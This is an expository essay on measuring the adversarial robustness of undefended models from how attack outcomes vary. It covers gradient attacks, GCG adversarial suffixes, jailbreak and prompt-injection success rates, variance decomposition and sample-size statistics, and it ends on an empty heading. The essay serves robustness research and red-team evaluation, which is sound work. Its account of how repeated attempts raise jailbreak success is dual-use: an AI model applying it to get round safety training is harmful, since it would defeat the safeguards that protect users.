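# Estimating the adversarial robustness of undefended models from the variability of attack outcomes

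## What adversarial robustness is and why one would estimate it without training robust models

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the changes can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then put the photograph in a different class.

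Text can't be changed imperceptibly, so attacks on language models usually add to it instead. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models they had fine-tuned to separate spam from legitimate email. One test email is an automated notice about a failed download, which is plainly not spam. To push the classifier towards the wrong answer, the attack appends ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The added text is gibberish to a human reader, and the email is still legitimate.

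A model's robustness is defined relative to a threat model, which is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. For images, the usual threat model is a bound ε on how much any single pixel may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is commonly 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. For the spam classifier, the attacker may put any ten tokens at the end of the prompt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge in the threat model. Knowledge matters in practice because a "white-box" attacker, who has the model's parameters, can compute gradients and search far more efficiently than a "black-box" attacker, who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Here, "threat model" means only the set of allowed changes, because the estimators depend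 mainly on that set.

Most of the literature uses two scores, which have different denominators. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives the current definitions. The attack success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack on which the attack succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then flips 450 of those, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. In general, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. Howe and colleagues exclude inputs the model initially got wrong, because an error on one of these under attack could mean either that the model lacks robustness or that it is bad at the task. For chat models, which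 have no correct label to flip, they start from harmful questions that the model refused and count a success when a second language model judges that it has now answered.

These rates are less comparable than they look. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is better, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity. For example, it is easy to make the mistake of comparing a success rate after one attempt with a success rate after a hundred.

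An undefended model is one with no training or added filter meant to resist the attack in question. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w stands for the model's parameters, x and y for an input and its label, S for the allowed changes to the input, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs that the attack finds. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a strong attack.

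### The attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This gave one undefended network an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits, though with a large ε of a quarter of the pixel range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back inside the allowed set after each one. It normally starts from a random point in that set, so two runs on the same image can end at different points. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

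Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the counterpart for text. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising single-token replacements, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

Random sampling does not use the gradient. The attacker adds random noise to the image, or ten random tokens to the prompt, and draws new noise or tokens if the attack fails.

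Attacks differ greatly in strength. Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was never intended as a strong attack, and that a model can defeat it through gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker while errors remain close by. Random noise is weaker still, as a linear model illustrates. If the model has n inputs with weights of size m, FGSM moves its output by ε·m·n, because every pixel pushes the same way. Random shifts of plus or minus ε mostly cancel, and typically move the output by about ε·m·√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so FGSM moves the output about 55 times as far as random noise typically does. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the comparison to carry over. Random sampling does have the advantages that gradient masking doesn't affect it and that it estimates a probability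 directly.

### Worst case, failure probability and repeated attempts

The word "robust" covers at least three quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model is worst-case robust on an input if no allowed change to that input makes it err, however rare such changes might be. The failure probability is the chance that a change drawn at random from a stated distribution makes the model err, so it depends on the distribution chosen. The probability that an attack succeeds within k attempts depends on the attack as well. If each attempt on a given input succeeds independently with probability θ, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^k (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*).

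*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness to attacks and to random noise on the same networks. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, reached 94.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after normal training. Twenty steps of PGD reduced that to 0.0%. Under uniform random noise of practically the same maximum size, the images it had classified correctly stayed correct 97.64% of the time. Nearly every image therefore has misclassified points within the allowed distance, but they fill only a small part of the space around it.

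The rarer a model's errors are, the harder they are to find by random sampling. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so a tester would almost certainly find none, even though a competent attacker might find one in seconds.

When an attempt is a single random draw, θ is the failure probability, and success within k attempts approaches the worst case as k grows without limit, unless the errors are so thin that random draws never land on them. When an attempt is a whole run of PGD from a random start, θ may be close to 1 on an image where random noise almost never causes an error. θ therefore depends on both the attack and the input.

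### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each have an attack success rate of 20% on a single attempt. In the first, the attack has probability θ = 0.2 of succeeding on each input. In the second, it always succeeds on a fifth of the inputs (θ = 1) and never on the rest (θ = 0). A tester who runs the attack once on each input and reports the average cannot tell the two models apart.

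An attacker who tries repeatedly can tell the two models apart. Against the first, the success rate rises to 36% after two attempts, 67% after five and 89% after ten, since 1 − 0.8^10 is about 0.89. Against the second, it stays at 20% however many attempts are made. The models differ in how θ varies from input to input, and running the attack several times on each input is enough to reveal that variation.

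Neither extreme is realistic, but real results are far from the first. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained digit classifier, which was 98.8% accurate on clean images. One run of 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2%, an attack success rate of roughly 6%. If every image had shared that θ, twenty runs from different random starts would have broken about 69% of them. But accuracy fell only to 90.4%, a success rate between 8% and 9%, so most images that survived one run survived all twenty.

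The noise measurements on the undefended ResNet-18 are similarly lopsided. Zhang and colleagues report an average failure probability of 2.36%, but 89.82% of the correctly classified images failed on at most 1% of noise draws. The remaining tenth must therefore have failed on at least 14% of draws on average, so the overall average describes few individual images well.

Language models show the pattern too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan tested that older Anthropic model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If θ had been 4.7% for every case, about 38% would have succeeded within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The lower observed rate at a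 hundred attempts suggests that some cases were much harder than others, although similar attempts, which fail together, would have a similar effect.

Jung and Szyller make the complaint about averages from the defender's side, arguing that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. They filled 1% of a training set with deliberately mislabelled examples that lay near a decision boundary, then trained a network adversarially. The usual attack success rate was 36.82%, but attacks restored the original label on 91.10% of the planted examples that the network had learned. Because these examples were chosen for their fragility, the 91.10% figure doesn't indicate how vulnerable ordinary inputs are, but it does suggest how much more vulnerable than average some inputs can be.

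### Why start from an undefended model

The direct way to find out how robust a model could become is to train a robust version and attack it. This is slow because every step of adversarial training includes an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, one pass through the training data took 3 seconds with normal training and 30 seconds with PGD adversarial training. A tenfold slowdown is manageable for a single small network, but not for someone choosing among thousands of designs. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports about 107,000 GPU hours for adversarially training 6,466 architectures on three datasets with three random seeds each.

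The question also tends to come up early, since a team may have to choose a base model before it has decided how to harden it. Adversarial training requires a choice of attack to train against, and Howe and colleagues point out that developers often do not know beforehand which attacks their models will face. In their experiments, none of the spam classifiers trained to resist strings at the end of the prompt reliably resisted similar strings at the beginning. Training a robust version of a model therefore takes substantial resources and may only show how robust the model can become to a specific kind of attack.

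Running the strongest available attack on each undefended candidate often fails to rank them, because the scores are often all the same. PGD, for example, may reduce every normally trained image classifier to an accuracy of around zero. Howe and colleagues had this problem with their language models, so they limited GCG to ten rounds on some tasks and two on others to keep success rates from clustering at 0% or 100%. Estimators that use variability measure finer differences: how often random noise causes an error, how the success rate rises with further attempts, and how unevenly the successes are spread across inputs.

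Such an estimate describes the model in its current state. It is not yet known whether it also predicts anything about the same model after a defence is added. The raw numbers do not carry over, since five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several of Howe and colleagues' tasks. The candidates might still rank in the same order, or the same inputs might still be the first to fail.

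### Undefended against what?

Whether a model is undefended depends on the attack. The spam classifiers that had learned to resist strings at the end of a prompt were still undefended against strings at the front. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets round this training, so a chat model with safety training counts as defended against jailbreaks even if jailbreaks easily succeed.

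Much of the recent evidence about repeated attempts nonetheless comes from models that have had safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed jailbreaking data from such versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 on 159 harmful prompts. Their results show how attack success varies across inputs when a defence is in place, and applying them to an undefended model requires a further assumption. Howe and colleagues built classifiers from Pythia, a family of openly documented language models with no safety training. These classifiers are fully undefended, but they perform much simpler tasks than a chat model does.

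## Where the variability of attack outcomes comes from

A single attack either succeeds or fails, but the outcome depends on several random draws. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model, a tester attacks it with GCG, and a second language model judges whether the response is harmful. The training run shuffles its data at random, so running the same code again would produce a slightly different model. The tester picks one harmful question from a large pool. GCG tries token replacements at random, so another run could find a different suffix. The chat model then samples its response, and the judge might label the same response differently if run again.

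Attack outcomes have six sources of variation: the trained copy of the model, the input, the attack's random seed, the perturbation drawn, the sampled response and the judge. These sources are nested, so each draw depends on the ones before it. Some attacks involve fewer sources. An image classifier always returns the same label for the same pixels, and checking the label requires no judge. When the attack is random noise, the seed only determines the perturbation, so the two are one source. With PGD, the seed sets the starting point, and the perturbation follows from it.

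An attacker faces one trained copy of the model and cannot redraw it, but can redraw everything that comes after the input by trying again. The per-input success rate θ is therefore an average over seeds, perturbations, responses and verdicts, for one model and one input, and a tester has to redraw all four to estimate it. A tester who finds one suffix and samples ten responses to it will learn how often that suffix works, which could be far from how often a fresh run of GCG works.

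### Splitting the variance in two

Write Y = 1 when an attempt succeeds and Y = 0 when it fails. On a given input, Y is a biased coin flip with mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). By the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, the variance of Y over all inputs and attempts equals the variance of those means plus the mean of those variances:

Var(Y) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

Var(θ) measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and E[θ(1 − θ)] measures how much outcomes vary by chance between attempts on the same input. If p is the average success rate, Var(θ) is E[θ²] − p² and E[θ(1 − θ)] is p − E[θ²]. Their sum is p(1 − p), the usual variance of a 0/1 outcome. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same identity to ordinary benchmark scores and calls the two terms data variance and prediction variance.

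Both models in the opening section had an average success rate of 20%, so both have a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the uniform model, every input had the same θ, so Var(θ) is 0 and all of the variance comes from luck. In the split model, θ was either 0 or 1, so Var(θ) is 0.16 and none of the variance comes from luck.

One attempt per input cannot reveal the difference, because every mixture of θs with an average of p produces the same distribution of zeros and ones. Attacking more inputs improves the estimate of p but gives no information about how θ varies across inputs.

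A second attempt on each input is enough. If the attempts are independent once the input is fixed, both succeed on that input with probability θ², so:

P(both succeed) − P(success)² = E[θ²] − p² = Var(θ)

The two attempts disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so half the rate of disagreement estimates the other term. The table gives the expected results of two attempts on each of 1,000 inputs. It adds a third model, which has the same 20% average and lies between the two extremes.

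| Model | Both succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds | Var(θ) | E[θ(1 − θ)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40 | 320 | 640 | 0 | 0.16 |
| In between | 100 | 200 | 700 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Split | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.16 | 0 |

For the in-between model, both attempts succeed on 10% of inputs, so the difference is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The standard error of this difference is about 0.007 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.017 with 159. With 159 inputs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.09, which rules out both extremes but is still quite wide.

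The independence condition is easy to break by accident. The difference between P(both succeed) and P(success)² measures the variance due to everything the two attempts share. If the tester reuses a suffix, luck in finding it counts as a difference between inputs. If the tester reuses the random seed and nothing else varies, the attempts always agree, so every model looks like the split one.

Two attempts per input also determine only the variance of θ, and very different distributions can have the same variance. The in-between model's figures fit an attack that succeeds half the time on 40% of inputs and never on the others, but they fit equally well an attack that always succeeds on 8.6% of inputs and succeeds one time in eight on the rest. Both attacks have a success rate of 20% after one attempt and 30% after two. After ten attempts, the first attack has reached 40%, its maximum, while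 the second has reached 76%. Predicting the effect of many attempts therefore requires more attempts per input or an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Why variance is not a robustness score

Low variance doesn't imply a robust model, because p(1 − p) is zero both for a model that never fails and for one that always does. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has the same variance, 0.09, as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Undefended image classifiers usually fail almost every time under PGD, so there is hardly any variance to divide among its sources.

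Shares of the variance can also mislead. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's brittleness as the share of its variance on a benchmark that comes from rewording the same question rather than from differences between questions. A similar share for attacks would be 100% for a model on which every attempt has a 1% chance of success, and 0% for a model that always fails on half of its inputs and never on the rest. The first model is more robust but would get the worse score. The share is still useful for judging how much a result depends on luck, provided the average is reported with it.

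Unlike the average alone, the decomposition indicates whether repeated attempts help the attacker. The success rate within two attempts is exactly p + E[θ(1 − θ)], so a second attempt raises the attacker's success rate by 16 percentage points against the uniform model, 10 against the in-between model and 0 against the split model.

### Training the same model again

Retraining a model can change its robustness far more than its accuracy. Howe and colleagues trained their Pythia classifiers in two stages, and chance could affect both. A long pretraining run produced a general language model, and a short fine-tuning run then turned it into a spam filter or another classifier. In a July 2024 version of the study, the team varied the stages separately by repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds and by starting it from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model that Pythia's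 developers saved every thousand steps during pretraining. The choice of checkpoint affected robustness more than the fine-tuning seed did. The spread in robustness was at least comparable to the effect of a tenfold change in model size.

Checkpoints from one pretraining run are an imperfect substitute for full, separate runs because they share most of their history, and separate runs might differ more. Clean accuracy is of little use for predicting how attack outcomes will vary. The smallest and largest Pythia spam classifiers were both at least 98% accurate before the attack.

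Another detail of the same work suggests that the trained copies differed widely. For their adversarial training experiments, Howe and colleagues cut the number of examples used to measure attack success from 2,000 to 200, and the variance of the success rate barely changed. A tenfold cut should roughly triple the error that comes from the choice of examples, so most of the variation must have come from something else, most likely differences between the trained models.

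This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between model sizes. In the 2025 version, GCG succeeded more often against the Pythia spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. The team used the median of at least three fine-tuning seeds, but every seed for a given size started from the same pretrained model. The backwards trend could therefore be a real effect of size or the result of one unlucky pretraining run.

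Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that the training seed has a very large effect on certified robustness, a stricter measure. An input is certified when a verifier program proves that no allowed change to it alters the model's answer. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using ordinary training and a different seed for each, and stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran the verifier on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes each.

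The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images certified averaged 81.6% at ε = 0.006 (standard deviation 22.3 points), 54.3% at ε = 0.007 (28.9 points) and 22.3% at ε = 0.008 (20.5 points).

The steep fall in the mean probably explains part of the spread. A small increase in ε lowers the average from 82% to 22%, so slight differences between networks in how far images lie from the nearest error produce large differences in the certified share. At a much smaller or larger ε, every network would have scored close to 100% or 0%, and the results would have varied little between seeds. The verifier also leaves an image uncertified if it runs out of time, so some of the spread could come from how easy each network is to analyse.

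The standard deviations were lower, between 4.9 and 11.8 points, on a second set of images, photographs of the surface of Mars that the networks sorted by whether they showed frost. Le and Cao also split each set of 100 images in half to see whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits, so some seeds did produce more robust networks, but it was as low as 0.311 for the Mars photographs. Most of the Mars standard deviations are close to the roughly 5 points expected from 100 independent coin flips, so much of that variation may reflect individual photographs rather than the networks' overall robustness.

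Attacking more inputs does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between copies. If copies of a design have success rates with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three copies has a standard error of 5.8 points no matter how many inputs the tester uses. A researcher comparing the robustness of two architectures has to account for this error, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model can ignore it, because it only cares about that copy. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers that reported gains of up to 9.85 points in certified robustness, and none gave confidence intervals.

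### Running the same attack again

The attack's own randomness has a much smaller effect on the average, at least when the attack is strong. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced an image attack that uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, and repeats with ever smaller squares. They ran it with ten random seeds on 1,000 images. Against an adversarially trained digit classifier, robust accuracy was 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points when the change to each pixel was limited, and 16.0% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points when the overall Euclidean length of the change was limited.

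The per-pixel version succeeded on every image with every seed against an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The success rate therefore did not vary, but the number of queries to the model did, averaging 72 per image with a standard deviation of 2 between seeds. The number of queries an attack needs can still distinguish between undefended models when the success rate no longer does.

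Different seeds could break different images and still reach the same total, so a steady average doesn't rule out luck on individual images. Testers can check this with random restarts, running the attack on each image many times from different starting points and counting the image as broken if any run succeeds.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, report an extreme case. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100 steps. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts, which lowered accuracy to 52.9%. The evaluator used only 1,000 test images, so the last figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the restarts may have lowered accuracy by anything from one to seven points. Even so, most of the images that survived one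 run must have had a θ below one in a thousand. If each of them had had a 0.1% chance of breaking on every further run, a thousand restarts would have broken 63% of them, but the observed fall was only about 7.5%.

An older experiment by Mądry and colleagues suggests why. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. But the runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. The loss evidently has many separate peaks of nearly equal height around an image.

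On most images, that common height is presumably well above or well below the level at which the model errs, so every run gives the same result. Restarts would then matter only on the few images where the height is close to that level. This fits the modest effect of restarts on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier with 40 steps of PGD. The effect was similar with 100 steps, where 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

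Gradient masking disrupts this pattern. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry's team with a Euclidean limit of 2.0, though it had been trained only against a per-pixel limit. Accuracy was 79.6% after one run of PGD, 67.4% after the best of ten runs, and 59.8% after the best of a hundred. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. A large gain from restarts can therefore be a sign that the attack is working poorly, and here a hundred restarts still left accuracy far above the worst case.

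Restarts can also raise success rates without changing the order of the models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use standard attention with versions that use differential attention, a newer variant. Starting PGD from three random points per image raised the success rates on all four datasets, and the models with differential attention were still at least as vulnerable as their standard counterparts. This is encouraging for ranking models with an attack that takes little compute, although PGD with three restarts is not much stronger than PGD with one.

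### Perturbations, responses and judges

A language model's responses depend considerably on the wording of the input. Romanou and colleagues altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, added characters and paraphrases, none of which changed the right answer. These alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. This figure is an upper bound because the team ran each version once, so it includes any randomness in the responses. It is also only a rough guide to how much the choice of adversarial suffix would matter, because the alterations were not attacks.

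*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much responses vary when the wording of the request stays fixed. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

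Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the twenty responses. The average was 24.9%, or 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal. More than half of the unstable requests had therefore received only refusals and partial answers. All four models had been through safety training, so these figures are for defended models.

Differences between inputs seem to have accounted for a large part of the variance. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, only 454 ever led to full compliance. For the median combination among those 454, Larsen calculated that an attacker should expect to need two queries, which corresponds to a θ of about a half. So θ was close to zero for 87% of all combinations and at least a half for about 6%, with relatively few in between.

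Temperature can shift the balance between the two terms while barely changing the average. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated success probabilities for 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the probabilities of individual prompts spread out greatly. A tester who looked only at the average would miss this change, which would probably matter to an attacker who could try repeatedly, because prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

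The attack success rate can also understate how many individual outcomes change between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the effect of leftover randomness in querying some models for a jailbreak benchmark at 1% to 3% of the attack success rate at most, but a larger number of individual outcomes could have changed.

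Judges make both random and consistent errors. To isolate the random errors, Larsen compared a judge's labels on pairs of character-for-character identical responses. The labels differed for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5. Two different judges disagreed more often, on 10.9% of responses. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

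More attempts will not average out a judge's consistent errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally distinguishes such errors from variation that averaging reduces. Variation from items, prompt wordings and repeated runs shrinks as the tester averages over more of them, but the effects of the temperature, the model and the scoring method shrink only if the tester varies those too.

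Beyer and colleagues point out that each further attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one, so repetition makes this kind of error worse. If a judge makes that mistake on 1% of refusals, independently each time, then after a hundred attempts per input it would count attacks on about 63% of inputs as successful, even if the model had refused every time.

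### How precise a success rate is

If a tester attacks n inputs once each and a fraction p of the attacks succeed, the standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 159 prompts, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaking data, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of √(0.16/159), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 14% to 26%. If two models were measured on separate sets of 159 prompts, their success rates would have to differ by almost 9 points to be statistically distinguishable at the usual 5% level.

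Beyer and colleagues argue that safety evaluations of language models are often too small and noisy to compare attacks and defences fairly. They cite published results based on 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. By their calculation, 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval for the success rate of 41.7% to 58.3%, without accounting for randomness in the responses.

Several attempts per input reduce the error, but only the part that comes from luck. With m attempts on each of n inputs, the standard error is:

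√( (Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/m) / n )

Ten attempts on each of the 159 prompts would cut the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.0 for the uniform model and to 2.1 for the in-between model. It would stay at 3.2 for the split model, because repeating an attack whose result never changes adds no information. Adding new prompts reduces both the error from differences between prompts and the error from chance variation between attempts on the same prompt.

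Testing both models on the same inputs is often an easier way to improve the comparison. Inputs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when the tester compares results input by input. Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Matching the results by problem reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. For attacks, the gain would depend on how much the vulnerable inputs overlap between the two models.

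The simple formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a standard error of zero. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution avoids the problem. If none of 159 attempts on separate prompts succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.9%.

All these intervals treat the prompts as a random sample of the requests that matter. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the attack success rate as an estimate for a stated distribution of attack goals, which would at least make clear what the sample is meant to represent. The intervals also don't account for differences in set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable combinations of chat template, token filter and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The rate was 47% without a system message (the standing instructions that precede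 a conversation).

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small samples. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes per prompt, so requiring larger datasets would exclude many academic groups from this research. Large effects are also visible in small samples, and 50 prompts were enough to show that some attacks succeed almost every time. But 50 prompts are too few to rank two undefended models whose attack success rates differ by a few points, or to show much about how θ varies between inputs.

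## From the error rate under random noise to the distance of the nearest error

The simplest estimator needs only random numbers and the model's predictions. A tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly, makes many noisy copies of it, and counts how often the model misclassifies a copy. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value gets a separate random change from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The tester then uses the error rate, μ, to estimate the distance from the input to the nearest error, which is how far a perfect attacker would have to move the input. Distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

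### The formula for a flat boundary

The inference depends on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose the boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes, and lies at distance d from the input. Let u be the unit vector pointing from the input toward the nearest point on the boundary, and let z be the noise. Noise at right angles to u only moves the input parallel to the boundary, so a noisy copy is an error exactly when the component of z along u is greater than d.

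The movement along u is u·z, a weighted sum of independent normal draws whose squared weights add up to 1. It is therefore itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of that function. Then:

μ = P(u·z > d) = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through a case with σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance d of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for an image with n pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is 5.54, or about 24 times d. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, it is 167 times d.

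A model that correctly classifies 99% of very noisy images can thus still make an error on an image extremely close to the clean image. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over 3,072 values, shifts each value by about one brightness step. To see errors at a useful rate, the tester has to use noise much larger than the changes an attacker is allowed to make.

The estimate is not very sensitive to sampling error in μ. Ten errors in 1,000 draws give a 95% interval for μ of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, which at σ = 0.1 puts d between 0.21 and 0.26. But large distances correspond to very low error rates. At the same σ, a distance of 0.6 implies one error in a billion draws. Special sampling methods can measure such rates, but the tester can often raise σ instead, until errors are common enough to count.

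### How closely image networks fit

Ford and colleagues tested five image networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images: the normally and adversarially trained networks that Mądry's team had published, and one trained on noisy images. The other two were versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is then 2.33σ from the image. They compared this predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find.

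Most of the results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Each point on the plots is the median over 50 images, so the agreement is for typical images and is weaker evidence about individual ones. PGD can also miss the nearest error, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

Two images that Ford and colleagues show in detail fit the prediction less well. For a CIFAR-10 image, they give a predicted distance of 0.081, but the attack found an error at 0.159. (The 0.21% error rate they state for this image would imply 0.115, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) The other is a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, Inception labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.246, but an attack aimed at a chosen class found an error at 0.189.

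An attack that could choose any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a much shorter distance from the panda, 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would have been classified as indris. Ford and colleagues do not report how many were. Unless a large share were, the boundary with that class curves sharply, and a tester relying on the copies classified as poodles would have overestimated the distance tenfold.

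Experiments with restricted attackers also provide evidence that boundaries are flat. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that a linear classifier in n dimensions withstands random noise about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to an attacker who may search only a random m-dimensional subspace. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error in the subspace is about √(n/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall. They measured the distances on 1,000 images for each of four networks, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

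This agreement is impressive, but pure noise is the case m = 1, a smaller subspace than any they measured. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the relation still holds with some curvature, but the amount allowed shrinks in proportion to m/n, so m = 1 is also the hardest case for the theory.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report results that fit a flat boundary less well. They trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and found an adversarial change for about 90% of test images. Around each of these images they drew 2,000 random changes, uniformly from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the adversarial change. The random changes exposed an error on 0.17% of the images when the radius was twice that length, 2.6% when it was five times, and 41% when it was ten times.

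Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance a, a random point in a ball of radius r falls beyond it with probability at most ½(1 − a²/r²)^(n/2), where n is the number of input values. For r = 10a and n = 3,072, this bound is one in ten million. The 2,000 draws per image should therefore have found an error for at most one image in 5,000, but they found one for 41% of images.

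This very large discrepancy in error rates corresponds to a modest one in distance. If every image had the same μ, a share of 41% would imply a μ of about 0.026%, and the formula would place the nearest error at six-tenths of the distance the attack had found. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed the nearest error. The formula therefore seems accurate to within a factor of about two for the typical CIFAR-10 image.

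### What holds for every boundary

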